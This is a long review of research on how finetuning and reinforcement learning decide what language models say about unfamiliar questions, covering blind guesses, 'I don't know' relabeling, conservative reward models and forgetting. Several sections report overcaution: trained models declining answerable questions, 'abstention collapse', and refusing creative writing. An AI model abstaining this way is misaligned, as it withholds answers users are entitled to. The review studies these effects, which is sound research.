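The image classifiers drifted toward a constant that reflected their whole training set. A finetuned language model learned most of what it knows before finetuning, so its default might come from the pretraining text, the finetuning data as a whole, or some part of that data. Kang and colleagues (2024) propose that it comes from the unfamiliar finetuning examples, which require knowledge the pretrained model lacks. If they are right, developers can choose what a model does with unfamiliar questions by changing only the target answers in those examples. They tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters.

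### The blind guess

Suppose a finetuning example asks where a little-known botanist was born, and the target answer is "Leipzig". If pretraining taught the model nothing about the botanist, a few passes over this example will barely link the name to the city. But thousands of other examples also answer birthplace questions by naming a town without hedging, and the model learns this pattern quickly because they all push its weights in the same direction. The pattern lowers the training loss even on questions the model can't answer, because a town is a better guess than a date. The model therefore learns to name a town without hedging, even when it hasn't learned which town is correct.

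Kang and colleagues describe the result as a hedged prediction or blind guess, and define it as

*P*₀ = the distribution *P* that minimizes Σ *L*(*P*, *s*ᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar finetuning examples.

*s*ᵢ is whatever the training uses to judge the response to example *i*. In supervised finetuning it is the target answer, and in reinforcement learning it is a rule that assigns rewards. The distribution *P* has to be the same for every question. The formula matches the one for the optimal constant solution, except that the sum leaves out examples the pretrained model could already answer.

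In supervised finetuning the loss is −log *P*(*s*ᵢ), so the blind guess, like the constant of a cross-entropy classifier, matches the frequencies of the target answers. Suppose a model knows nothing about 100 multiple-choice questions, and the answer is B for half of them and C for the other half. Assigning equal probability to A, B, C and D gives a loss of log 4, about 1.39, per question. Splitting the probability equally between B and C halves the loss to log 2, about 0.69, even though the model still knows nothing about the subject.

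The hypothesis is that a model learns to make this guess on unfamiliar finetuning examples and later makes it on other unfamiliar questions. The model's output should move gradually toward the blind guess as questions become less familiar.

To test that, Kang and colleagues needed to measure unfamiliarity. For multiple-choice questions, they showed the pretrained model each question after five solved examples and recorded the probabilities it gave to the four letters. The unfamiliarity score is

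*u* = −log(probability of the right letter).

A question scores about 0.05 if the pretrained model gives the right letter a probability of 95%, 1.39 if it gives each of the four letters 25%, and 3.0 if it gives the right letter 5%. Questions that scored above 0.36 counted as unfamiliar, meaning that the model gave the right letter a probability below about 70%.

This score mixes ignorance with error. A score of 3.0 means that the model leaned heavily toward a wrong letter, not that it had no idea, and such a question may not register as unfamiliar inside the network. The cutoff is also broad enough to put a question that the model would probably get right, with 65% on the correct letter, in the same class as one it knows nothing about.

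### Wrong answers that moved to B and C

The first experiment used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. Kang and colleagues finetuned two copies of Llama 2 on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar questions. For the first copy, they spread the target answers evenly over the four letters. For the second, they kept the even spread on the familiar questions but made the targets for the unfamiliar ones half B and half C. The training was otherwise the same.

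When new questions were familiar, both copies tended to favor the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, while the second copy's approached 50% each for B and C. The second copy shifted toward B and C even when the right answer was A or D.

The second copy's predictions moved toward the average of the unfamiliar half of its finetuning set. This helps rule out the explanation that they drifted toward the average of the whole set, as the image classifiers' predictions did. In that case, they would have settled at 37.5% each for B and C and 12.5% each for A and D, because half of the training questions had evenly spread answers.

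The second copy must also have had some way to tell the two halves apart, since nobody marked the questions as familiar or unfamiliar. It couldn't have used the researchers' score, which requires knowing the right answer. Finetuning supplied a new response, but the trigger was something already present in the pretrained model, which the experiment doesn't identify. Hard questions cluster in certain subjects, so the model may partly have learned, for example, to answer abstract algebra questions with B or C.

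### Where the "I don't know" labels go

An inclination toward B and C is no use to anyone, but the same method can install a fallback. For this, Kang and colleagues turned to TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions with short written answers. They had the model answer each question 12 times, and counted the question as unfamiliar if more than six of the answers were wrong. Then they compared three ways of labeling the finetuning data:

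- Every question kept its true answer.
- Familiar questions kept their true answers, and "I don't know" replaced the answers to unfamiliar ones.
- "I don't know" replaced the same number of answers, but without regard to whether the questions were familiar.

The model trained only on true answers gave more false answers as the test questions became less familiar. The model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that response more often instead. The third model had just as much practice saying "I don't know", but didn't learn to reserve it for questions beyond its knowledge.

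The blind guess explains why. Suppose 400 of 1,000 training questions are unfamiliar. If all 400 are labeled "I don't know", the blind guess for an unfamiliar question is always "I don't know". If the 400 labels are scattered at random instead, only about 160 land on unfamiliar questions. The other 240 unfamiliar questions keep their confident answers, so the blind guess is "I don't know" 40% of the time and a plausible invention 60% of the time. The 240 labels that land on questions the model could have answered teach it to abstain too often.

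This control matters to anyone who wants to use someone else's dataset of abstentions. Models differ in what they know, so labels that match one model's gaps will only partly match another's. Where they don't match, they work like random labels.

Kang and colleagues finetuned only Llama 2 7B, which is small and old, but experiments on other models had similar results. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) relabeled questions for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized model from Google. The model had never answered half of their training questions correctly, in 170 attempts at each. When they finetuned it on the true answers, it answered every test question and got 43.0% right. When they replaced the answers to the unknown half with "I don't know", it answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right.

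Over all the test questions, that means wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, while right answers fell from 43% to about 36%. Abstaining on the same number of questions at random would have cut right answers by about 18 points instead of 7. The model trained on the relabeled questions therefore had some skill at choosing when to abstain, although it still lost about one in six of its right answers.

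Ordinary finetuning can also remove a model's existing fallback. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B, which abstained on an average of about 15% of questions across four question sets. After supervised finetuning on true answers alone, it never abstained. Its wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 75.2% of questions, and its right answers fell from 32.1% to 24.8%.

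In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) report the closest recent counterpart to the random-label control. They worked with long answers, which can mix familiar and unfamiliar facts, so they divided each training answer into separate claims. For each claim, they asked the base model five differently worded questions and sampled two answers to each question. They counted a claim as known if at least two of the questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one.

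They then finetuned Qwen 3 4B on three versions of the data. Each version had the same prompts, the same 302 refusals and the same number of ordinary answers. Only the mix of claims in the ordinary answers differed.

| Share of factual claims in the training answers that the model knew | Refusals, out of 500 requests for biographies | Share of claims that Wikipedia supported | Number of supported claims |
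|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

The training data always contained 302 refusals, but the finetuned model refused anywhere from 4 to 214 requests. According to the blind-guess account, this is because refusals depend on what else the model is trained to say about unfamiliar subjects. If the ordinary answers are full of claims it doesn't know, most of its training on unfamiliar material teaches it to state something anyway. With those claims removed, that training mainly teaches it to refuse.

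The experiment does not separate the effect of known claims from that of length, because the answers with more known claims were also longer, averaging 16.5 claims against 12.6 in the version with none. The most cautious model made far fewer supported claims in total because it wrote far fewer biographies. In a related run, Becker and colleagues found that a model finetuned to be cautious in this way refused 30 of 541 test instructions, mostly requests for creative writing, where there was no fact to get wrong.

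Becker and colleagues trained their model on general instructions and tested it on biographies, so its caution had to carry over to a different kind of request. Kang and colleagues gave Llama 2 and PaLM 2 an easier task, drawing the test questions from the same collections as the finetuning data to keep unfamiliar facts separate from unfamiliar kinds of question. Their results therefore show that developers can choose a default for quiz questions by finetuning on quiz questions, but not what the model would do with other kinds of request.

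### Making abstention pay

Reinforcement learning has no target answers to relabel. The blind guess is whatever response earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions, so developers can change it by changing the rewards. Kang and colleagues used MMLU again, adding a fifth option, E, for abstaining. They trained one copy of Llama 2 with each of the two reward schemes from the first section. Both schemes gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, but abstaining earned −3 under the first and 0 under the second.

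A model that knows nothing about a question with four possible answers is right a quarter of the time, so guessing earns on average

¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−3) = 0.5 − 2.25 = −1.75.

That is better than −3 but worse than 0, so the first copy should guess on unfamiliar questions and the second should abstain. Both did, and both still favored the right letter on familiar questions. Changing one number in the reward rule had changed the model's default.

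*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested several rewards for abstaining with two newer small models, using four-option medical exam questions. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a random guess earned ¼ − ¾ = −0.5 on average. The second column below gives the confidence above which answering is better than abstaining, calculated with the formula in the first section.

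| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Granite 3.3 2B abstained | Qwen 3 4B abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, no more than a random guess would earn on average, neither model abstained. Above that, abstention rose with the reward, as it should. However, with a reward of 0, Granite answered only about a fifth of the questions and got roughly 70% of those right, so it was withholding answers that would have earned more than abstaining. With a reward of 0.3, it stopped answering altogether. The test set had only about 100 questions, which makes any single figure uncertain by up to about ten points, but a gap of 62 points between two models under the same rewards is too large to be noise.

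*KARL* (2026) calls this failure "abstention collapse" and traces it to the way training compares replies. The usual method generates several replies to the same question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions always score above average and are strengthened. Most of what the model learns about abstention comes from such groups, so training mostly pushes it toward abstaining.

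Larger models and broader tests give the same basic result. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward of 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and varied only the reward for abstaining. When abstaining earned −1, the model answered every question and got 63.3% wrong. When abstaining earned 0, it abstained on 48.5% of the questions and answered 20.5% wrongly, while its share of right answers fell only from 36.7% to 31.0%. A Qwen model showed the same pattern, though its share of right answers fell more.

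A reward can only strengthen a response that the model sometimes gives, so Kang and colleagues started with a model they had finetuned to choose E half the time. Jha and colleagues tested Granite without such finetuning. On open-ended math problems, it said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its replies before reinforcement learning. After training that rewarded abstaining over wrong answers, the rate was zero, because there had been almost no abstentions to reward.

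They then finetuned Granite to say "I don't know" before the reinforcement learning began, either on a random 30% of the questions or on those the model had got wrong. The results complicate the lesson of the TriviaQA control. On the medical questions, the random labels led Granite to abstain 21% of the time, but it got only 49% of the remaining questions right, compared with 47% when it had to answer everything, which is what one would expect if it abstained almost at random. On the math problems, though, the targeted labels failed. The model abstained 44% of the time and got 39% of the rest right, compared with 50% before training, whereas the model with random labels got 57% right. Jha and colleagues suspect that there were too many targeted labels, since about 60% of the training answers had become "I don't know" and the model never recovered. If so, putting the labels on the right questions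 isn't enough when they make up too much of the data.

The rewards don't fully determine a model's behavior either. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports a scheme that gave 1 for a right answer, 1 for expressing uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer. A model could earn the maximum reward by abstaining every time, but Qwen3-8B kept answering and abstained mainly where it would have been wrong. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. According to the paper, this happened because the smallest change in behavior that raises the reward is to keep confident right answers and replace doubtful ones. The blind guess identifies the response that training favors, but how far a model moves toward it also depends on the model's initial behavior and how strongly training keeps it close to that behavior.

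### When the reward model hallucinates

Long answers are harder to relabel. If a biography contains ten statements and the model knows only six of them, somebody would have to write a version with just those six, and do the same for every biography and every new model. Kang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each biography the model writes. They scored the biographies with FActScore, an automated tool that splits a text into short factual statements and checks each one against retrieved documents. Each true statement earned +2 and each false one −3.

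Leaving a statement out doesn't lower the score, so the 60% threshold from the first section applies here too, and including a statement the model is less sure of lowers the score on average. When the person is obscure, the best policy is therefore to write a short or vague biography. If the score had only counted true statements, inventing details would never have lowered it, and the best policy would have been to write as many details as possible.

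Running FActScore on every text produced during reinforcement learning would have been too slow and expensive. The usual solution is to train a *reward model*, a second language model that learns to predict the scores. But a reward model has gaps in its knowledge too. If those gaps include a person called Yinghui Yu, it may give a high score to the false sentence "Yinghui Yu is an American mathematician". Reinforcement learning then trains the first model to make more of the false claims that the reward model misses.

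Kang and colleagues applied their theory to the reward model, which should also fall back on a blind guess for unfamiliar examples, namely the typical score of such examples in its training data. The standard practice is to train the reward model on text from another source, and they used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model much more knowledgeable than Llama 2 7B. GPT-3.5's biographies contain many true statements about people unfamiliar to Llama 2, so a reward model built on Llama 2 learns that claims about unfamiliar people are often true.

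If 70% of the unfamiliar statements in the training data are true, the reward model's default score for a statement it can't classify as true or false is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = +0.5, so adding an invented statement raises the reward. If only 20% are true, the default is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2, and adding one lowers the reward. A reward model with a negative default is *conservative*. It still can't distinguish true claims about Yinghui Yu from false ones, but it gives both low scores.

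To build one, Kang and colleagues used the model's own mistakes. They took these steps:

1. They finetuned Llama 2 7B in the ordinary way to write biographies.
2. They had the finetuned model write biographies of both well-known and obscure people.
3. They labeled the statements in 10,000 of these texts with FActScore.
4. They trained a reward model on the labels, starting from the same Llama 2 7B.

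The writer and the reward model come from the same base model, so they have the same gaps in knowledge. When the writer doesn't know a person, most of what it writes about them is false, so the examples unfamiliar to the reward model mostly have low scores. The standard reward model was trained with the same prompts and the same number of labeled texts, and the only difference was that GPT-3.5 wrote the texts.

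On held-out samples from the finetuned writer, the standard reward model greatly overestimated the scores of texts on unfamiliar subjects, but the conservative one did not. Kang and colleagues then used each reward model to train a writer by reinforcement learning. They repeated the procedure for plot summaries of books and films. The table shows the average share of statements that were true.

| | Supervised finetuning only | With the standard reward model | With the conservative reward model |
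|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Plots | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

(Another version of the paper gives 0.50 and 0.59 for the two biography models trained by reinforcement learning. The order is the same.)

At every level of familiarity, the model trained with the conservative reward model produced at least as many true statements as the one trained only with supervised finetuning, and far fewer false ones. It therefore didn't raise its share of true statements just by saying very little. Its default was to be vague, although nobody had written vague summaries for it to imitate. For *The Odessa File*, a title that appears 551 times in the pretraining text that Kang and colleagues searched, the supervised model opened with an invented colonel facing a firing squad in 1945, while the other model described "a thriller set in post-World War II Germany".

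There are two reasons for caution about these results. FActScore both supplied the training labels and judged the final texts, so the models may have learned some of its quirks. The conservative reward model also had an advantage besides its low default, because it trained on the same kind of text it would later score, while the standard one trained on GPT-3.5's texts. A reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts, but with low scores for everything unfamiliar to Llama 2, would have separated the two effects.

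The labels on the model's own texts are essential. Becker and colleagues tested an older method that finetunes a model on its own unlabeled answers, on the theory that these contain only what it knows. It didn't help. In biographies, 34.0% of the claims had support, compared with 36.0% after ordinary finetuning. The model's answers are full of inventions, and imitating them teaches it to keep inventing. With labels, a reward model can learn from the same answers to give inventions a low score.

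Scoring long answers remained difficult as models improved. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that even the strongest models of the time judged long answers unreliably because they hallucinated while judging. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes an approach much like the conservative one. It uses no retrieval during training and bases the reward on verified facts that the base model has already stated.

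### What new facts do to old ones

Unfamiliar finetuning examples teach a model to guess when it doesn't know, and they can also make it wrong about things it did know. Gekhman and colleagues studied the second effect by finetuning PaLM 2-S on different mixtures of facts it already knew and facts it didn't, then testing it on other questions.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer with the known ones. Its accuracy on the test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had picked up most of the known examples and few of the unknown. Up to that point the unknown examples were harmless, and removing them made almost no difference to accuracy. With further training, the model gradually memorized them, and its accuracy fell in proportion:

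accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the data that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned).

If half the data is unknown, memorizing all of it should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 points. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. A model that had memorized only unknown facts got 55.8% right on a group of questions that the pretrained model had answered reliably, down from 95.6% when training was at its best. Accuracy also fell, but by less, on kinds of question that weren't in the training data.

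Stopping training early easily prevents this damage, but it doesn't keep the model from guessing blindly. The model whose training stopped at its peak still answered every question, including the 57% it got wrong. A model needs many repetitions to memorize a fact about one obscure person, but far fewer to learn to answer every question confidently.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model forgets because it learns a habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) challenge that explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They first reproduced the forgetting in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, whose accuracy on known facts dropped by about 15 points. Then they taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B which countries a set of made-up places were in. In one version the places had names that resembled real cities, such as "Bergadena",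 made from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other they had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

After training on a million invented facts, the model's accuracy on real cities fell by 39 points when the invented places had city-like names and by no more than 4 when they had codes. A habit of answering questions about unknown places cannot explain this difference, because both versions give the model equal practice at it. With 10,000 facts, Kaplan and colleagues also tried names that were part city and part code. Accuracy fell further as the names became more city-like, by 2.1 points for pure codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for the intermediate names, and 10.3 for the most city-like names.

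They explain this with a simple model of memory. The network represents each place as a list of numbers, *k*, and uses it to look up the country. When training teaches the network that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of any answer for Milan changes by roughly

learning rate × (how much the lesson favors that answer) × (*k* for Bergadena · *k* for Milan).

The last factor is large if the network represents the two places similarly, so training it to place Bergadena in Greece also makes it more likely to place Milan there. If a code replaces the name Bergadena, its representation is less similar to Milan's, and the same training has little effect on Milan. The account predicts which facts the training will damage more, but not how much more.

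If interference is the cause, a model should be able to learn new facts without losing old ones. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model during training whenever its predictions moved away from those of an earlier copy. The loss on known facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost all of the new facts. They also tried training only the network's attention layers, which move information between words. The model then kept the old facts and learned the question format, but it learned hardly any new facts.

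This is good evidence against the habit explanation for forgetting. It is weaker evidence against the blind guess, because Kaplan and colleagues measured the damage only with questions whose answers the model had known. They didn't test what the model would say about a place it had never encountered, which is the case that concerned Kang and colleagues. A model could easily keep its knowledge of Milan and still invent a country for every unknown town.

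But the two kinds of harm may be connected. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major, and taught some of these facts to Qwen2.5-1.5B. They then finetuned it on questions about all four attributes, but for one attribute they used only facts it had not been taught. The model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people it had been taught about earlier. The damage was much milder when the finetuning data also included some previously taught facts about that attribute, even with the same number of new facts.

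Inside the network, they found that the model drew less on the person's name as it began its answer. That makes sense if every question about majors in the finetuning data concerns a stranger, since the name then doesn't help predict the answer. But when the model ignores the name, its response is close to a blind guess, even about people it knows. Adding a small number of known facts near the end of training restored much of the network's attention to names and reduced the errors.

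### Questions the model half knows

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory describes wholly unfamiliar questions, and that many real questions are partly familiar. In the data that Gekhman and colleagues used, the pretrained model reliably got 24% of the questions right, never got 36% right, and got the other 40% right on only some attempts.

These questions are valuable for training. When Gekhman and colleagues finetuned the model only on facts it recalled reliably, it got 40.5% of the test questions right. When they used facts it recalled only some of the time, it got 43.6% right. Nearly all of the gain came from test questions of that same kind, where accuracy rose from 60.1% to 69.9%. The model had apparently learned to make better use of knowledge it could not recall reliably. Replacing the answers to such questions with "I don't know" would lose that benefit and teach the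 model to abstain where training could have improved its accuracy.

Relabeling still requires a cutoff, and the cutoff implies a judgment about how harmful errors are. Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to TriviaQA questions that Llama 2 got wrong more than six times out of 12, which in effect trained it to answer when its chance of being right was at least half. That is the best policy if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and abstaining does neither. The operator with the train connections, who needed 70% confidence, would have to relabel every question that the model got right fewer than nine times out of 12. If the trains later ran more often, making mistakes less harmful, the operator would have to relabel the data and finetune the model again.

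## Whether abstention training carries over to new subjects, and what it costs

The Llama 2 relabeling experiments tested the model on the same kinds of quiz question it was trained on. But no developer can collect examples from every subject people will ask about, so training a model to say "I don't know" is much more useful if the behavior carries over to other subjects.

The method in those experiments derives from R-Tuning, which Hanning Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023. As An, Lou and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Purging the Gray Zone*, a developer changes the target answer to "I don't know" for every training question the model gets wrong, then finetunes the model on the full set. In some versions, the target is instead the true answer followed by an expression of doubt. Most later methods change how the developer sorts the questions or how much each one counts in training.

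### A label that fits one model at one moment

Whether a question is labeled "I don't know" depends on the model and on how many times the developer asks it. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. If the developer asks once, the question has a 60% chance of being labeled "I don't know". If the developer asks five times and uses the label only when every answer is wrong, the chance is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

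How the developer grades the answers matters just as much. For *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), researchers at the South Korean company Naver and two universities had Llama 3.2 3B attempt each training question five times. When they accepted only exact matches with the reference answer, the model failed all five attempts on 40.0% of the science questions. When a second language model judged whether the answers meant the same thing, that figure fell to 14.4%. On a sample of answers to general-knowledge and medical questions, a human annotator agreed with the second model more than 93% of the time, but with exact matching only 63% to 71% of the time. A developer who relied on exact matching would therefore have taught Llama to say "I don't know" to about a quarter of the science questions because of how it had worded its answers.

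The labels also describe the model as it was before finetuning. Finetuning can improve a model's recall of facts it gets right only some of the time, so some labels may be out of date before training ends.

### Tests on other kinds of question

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, tested whether training on questions about time carries over to other tasks. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on questions that came with a document, such as who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. The correct reply was "No Answer", because she had divorced in 1965. They then tested the models on three datasets unrelated to time: HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text; MMLU, which contains exam questions; and SQuAD, which has questions about a passage that may not contain the answer.

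The table shows how many unanswerable questions each model abstained on, with its unwarranted abstentions in parentheses. The trained models in these rows used the easier half of the time questions.

| | HellaSwag (240 unanswerable) | MMLU (240) | SQuAD (1,531) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model before training | 7 (44) | 17 (60) | 193 (19) |
| 7B after supervised finetuning | 33 (134) | 42 (92) | 1,062 (330) |
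| 1.5B model before training | 36 (267) | 18 (103) | 1,266 (1,047) |
| 1.5B after supervised finetuning | 43 (161) | 28 (133) | 1,052 (665) |
| 1.5B after reinforcement learning | 5 (1) | 8 (1) | 11 (4) |

On HellaSwag and MMLU, the larger model still failed to abstain on more than 80% of the unanswerable questions after training, and most of its abstentions were unwarranted. It improved far more on SQuAD, probably because SQuAD, like the training task, pairs a text with a question that the text may not answer. The smaller model's correct abstentions on SQuAD fell, although Zhou and colleagues report consistent improvements. But its unwarranted abstentions fell faster, so it did become somewhat more selective.

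Reinforcement learning made the 1.5B model better than GPT-4o at answering the time questions, but the model almost stopped abstaining on the other collections because its reward favored answering. Apart from a bonus for correct formatting, an exactly right answer earned 2, a warranted abstention earned 1 and an unwarranted one earned nothing. Only 12.4% of the easier time questions were unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would earn 0.124 on average. A model that always answered would earn more if it got just over 6% of the questions exactly right. When Zhou and colleagues raised the share of unanswerable questions to half, the model always abstained.

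Supervised finetuning can also leave a model abstaining far too often on new subjects. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) applied R-Tuning to Llama 3 8B, using fill-in-the-blank questions from the Pararel collection, and compared it with the paper's own reinforcement-learning method, FiSCoRe. In FiSCoRe, the model answers each question ten times, and a second model groups the answers by meaning. The model earns a reward for saying "sure" after an answer that at least half of the attempts agree with, and "unsure" after any other. It also earns a reward for a correct answer. Saying "unsure" counts as abstaining. The table gives the share of questions each version answered correctly.

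| Test questions | Before training | After R-Tuning | After FiSCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pararel (used in training) | 48.8% | 40.5% | 59.4% |
| TriviaQA | 68.4% | 26.3% | 61.7% |
| Natural Questions (from Google searches) | 37.1% | 10.8% | 21.7% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 65.3% | 14.6% | 52.4% |

R-Tuning made the model lose about a sixth of its right answers on Pararel and more than three quarters on SciQ. The model carried over the habit of abstaining, but not the ability to tell when it needed to.

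FiSCoRe probably transferred better mainly because it uses reinforcement learning, and less because it generates new answers as the model changes, which keeps its labels current. An and Xu also trained two models on identical data whose labels reflected how much the original model's answers varied. The one that learned by imitation got 9.2% of the SciQ questions right, while the one that learned by reinforcement got 46.4%. Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect on abstention in the time experiments, where the reward heavily favored answering.

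The choice of training questions also matters. An and colleagues later applied R-Tuning to the same Llama model using TriviaQA questions on a wide range of subjects. Their reliability score averages how well the model keeps the original model's right answers and how well it abstains where the original was wrong, and the average is low if either part is low. On SciQ the model scored 63.5 out of 100, compared with 39.5 for the one trained on Pararel. Part of the gap may come from differences in how the two papers graded answers, but varied questions probably teach a more general habit than fill-in-the-blank sentences do.

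### Weighting examples by how well the model knows them

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* proposes a gentler form of the recipe called knowledge-weighted finetuning. Each training question gets a score *s*, the share of five attempts that the model got right. The question is then weighted by (5*s* + 1)/6, so one the model got wrong every time counts one sixth as much as one it got right every time. If all five attempts fail, the target is still the true answer, followed by a marker that means "I don't know".

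The finetuned model gives an answer to every question and adds the marker when in doubt. Each reply is therefore right with a marker (*A*), wrong with a marker (*B*), right without one (*C*) or wrong without one (*D*). The paper uses three measures:

- *Needless doubt* (the paper's term is "abstain false positive rate") is *A*/(*A* + *C*), the share of right answers that carry a marker.
- *Marker precision* is *B*/(*A* + *B*), the share of markers that accompany wrong answers.
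- The *combined score* is the average of (*C* + α*B*)/*N* × (*C* − α*A*)/*N* as α goes from 0 to 1, multiplied by 100. *N* is the number of questions, and α sets both the credit for a warranted marker and the penalty for a needless one.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, with *A* = 10, *B* = 40, *C* = 30 and *D* = 20. Needless doubt is 25%, marker precision is 80%, and the combined score is about 12. The score can be negative if most of the right answers carry markers.

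The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on general, medical and science questions, then tested it on two collections it had not seen, RefuNQ and SelfAware.

| | RefuNQ, R-Tuning | RefuNQ, weighted | SelfAware, R-Tuning | SelfAware, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless doubt (lower is better) | 73.3% | 19.7% | 70.7% | 17.1% |
| Marker precision | 81.6% | 91.0% | 74.7% | 87.5% |
| Combined score | −1.9 | 5.7 | −2.0 | 9.9 |

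Precision looks high for both methods because the models got most of these questions wrong. The weighted model answered 21.5% of the RefuNQ questions and 30.9% of the SelfAware questions correctly, so random markers would have had about 79% and 69% precision. If R-Tuning's accuracy was similar, as the paper indicates, its markers were only a few points better than random. The weighted model's markers were 12 to 18 points better than random, which is good evidence that some ability to recognize its own errors carried over.

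Most of the improvement seems to come from the stricter labels rather than the weighting. On the general questions, needless doubt fell from 50.2% with R-Tuning to 22.3% with the stricter labels and equal weights, and to 11.4% with the full method. The medical and science questions showed the same pattern.

The paper reports that accuracy on the medical questions falls only slightly, from 20.4% after ordinary finetuning to 18.5%. But these figures count an answer as right even if the model attaches an "I don't know" to it. If those answers don't count as right, the weighted model's accuracy drops to about 14.5% and R-Tuning's to about 5%. The method greatly reduces the accuracy lost to abstention training, but the loss is larger than the reported figures suggest.

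### Learning the wording instead of the situation

A trained model can pass a test of abstention without using the evidence that should determine whether it abstains. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about a home from a robot's camera images. If a resident asks whether the bathroom floor is wet and the robot has not been in the bathroom, the model should abstain. They took 1,636 answerable questions from an existing collection and had annotators write an equal number that a robot could not answer. Some of these referred to an object that wasn't there, or to one of several similar objects without saying which.

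Finetuning raised abstention recall in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, from 26.9% to 83.3%, and 89% of the finetuned model's abstentions were correct. However, recall was also 83.3% with randomized images and 86.1% with no images. A simple classifier that only counted the words in each question reached 85.1%.

The unanswerable questions contained telltale words, such as "who", which often appeared in questions about events the camera had missed. The finetuned model gave the same response to a question in different homes, even when the answer was visible in only one of them. Since the test questions came from the same collection, relying on the wording worked on them too. Testing the model on a new collection of questions, or on the same questions in other homes, would probably reveal the problem.

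This is a reason to be cautious about high abstention scores in general. The MMLU experiments with Llama 2 did not settle whether the model had learned to recognize its own ignorance or only hard subjects, and here a similar shortcut explains nearly the whole result. A developer can check for such a shortcut before finetuning by training a classifier on the wording alone.

### How many answers the caution costs

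Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built *DeclineCraft*, a test of 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft in which the wording of a question gives much less indication of whether it can be answered. For each question, software searched a copy of the game's wiki from 31 March 2025 and gave the model five passages. The copy contains the answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 are about later additions to the game, such as how much protection copper horse armor gives. The old pages describe leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, so a model could easily be led to guess. A classifier that saw only the phrasing, without the names of items, could barely tell the two groups of questions apart.

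To abstain correctly, a model must acknowledge that the information is missing. It fails if it says that copper horse armor does not exist, because it can't know what the game's developers have added since. The *attempt rate* is the share of answerable questions that a model tries to answer. Accuracy, in the last column below, covers all the answerable questions, with half credit for partly correct answers and none for abstentions.

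| Model | Correct abstentions | Attempt rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B, finetuned from it | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B, finetuned from it | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 87.7% | 78.7% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 83.3% | 95.7% | 69.5% |

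Other researchers had trained the two Trust-Align models to answer from retrieved documents and otherwise abstain. The training worked very well on the 300 unanswerable questions. But Trust-Align 3B also declined 395 of the 700 answerable questions and gave less than half as many right answers as the model it was trained from.

Trust-Align 3B tended to decline the harder questions, but the difference was modest. The original model correctly answered 43.2% of the questions that Trust-Align 3B declined and, by subtraction, about 57% of those it attempted. Trust-Align 3B therefore declined many questions that the original model could answer.

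### Moving along a trade-off or beyond it

Suppose a model attempts 95 of 100 answerable questions and abstains on 40 of 100 unanswerable ones. With a higher confidence threshold, it might attempt 70 of the answerable questions and abstain on 80 of the unanswerable ones. It would abstain correctly more often but answer fewer questions it could have answered, because it is no better at telling the two kinds apart. A model that had improved at this could abstain on 80 of the unanswerable questions and still attempt 95 of the answerable ones.

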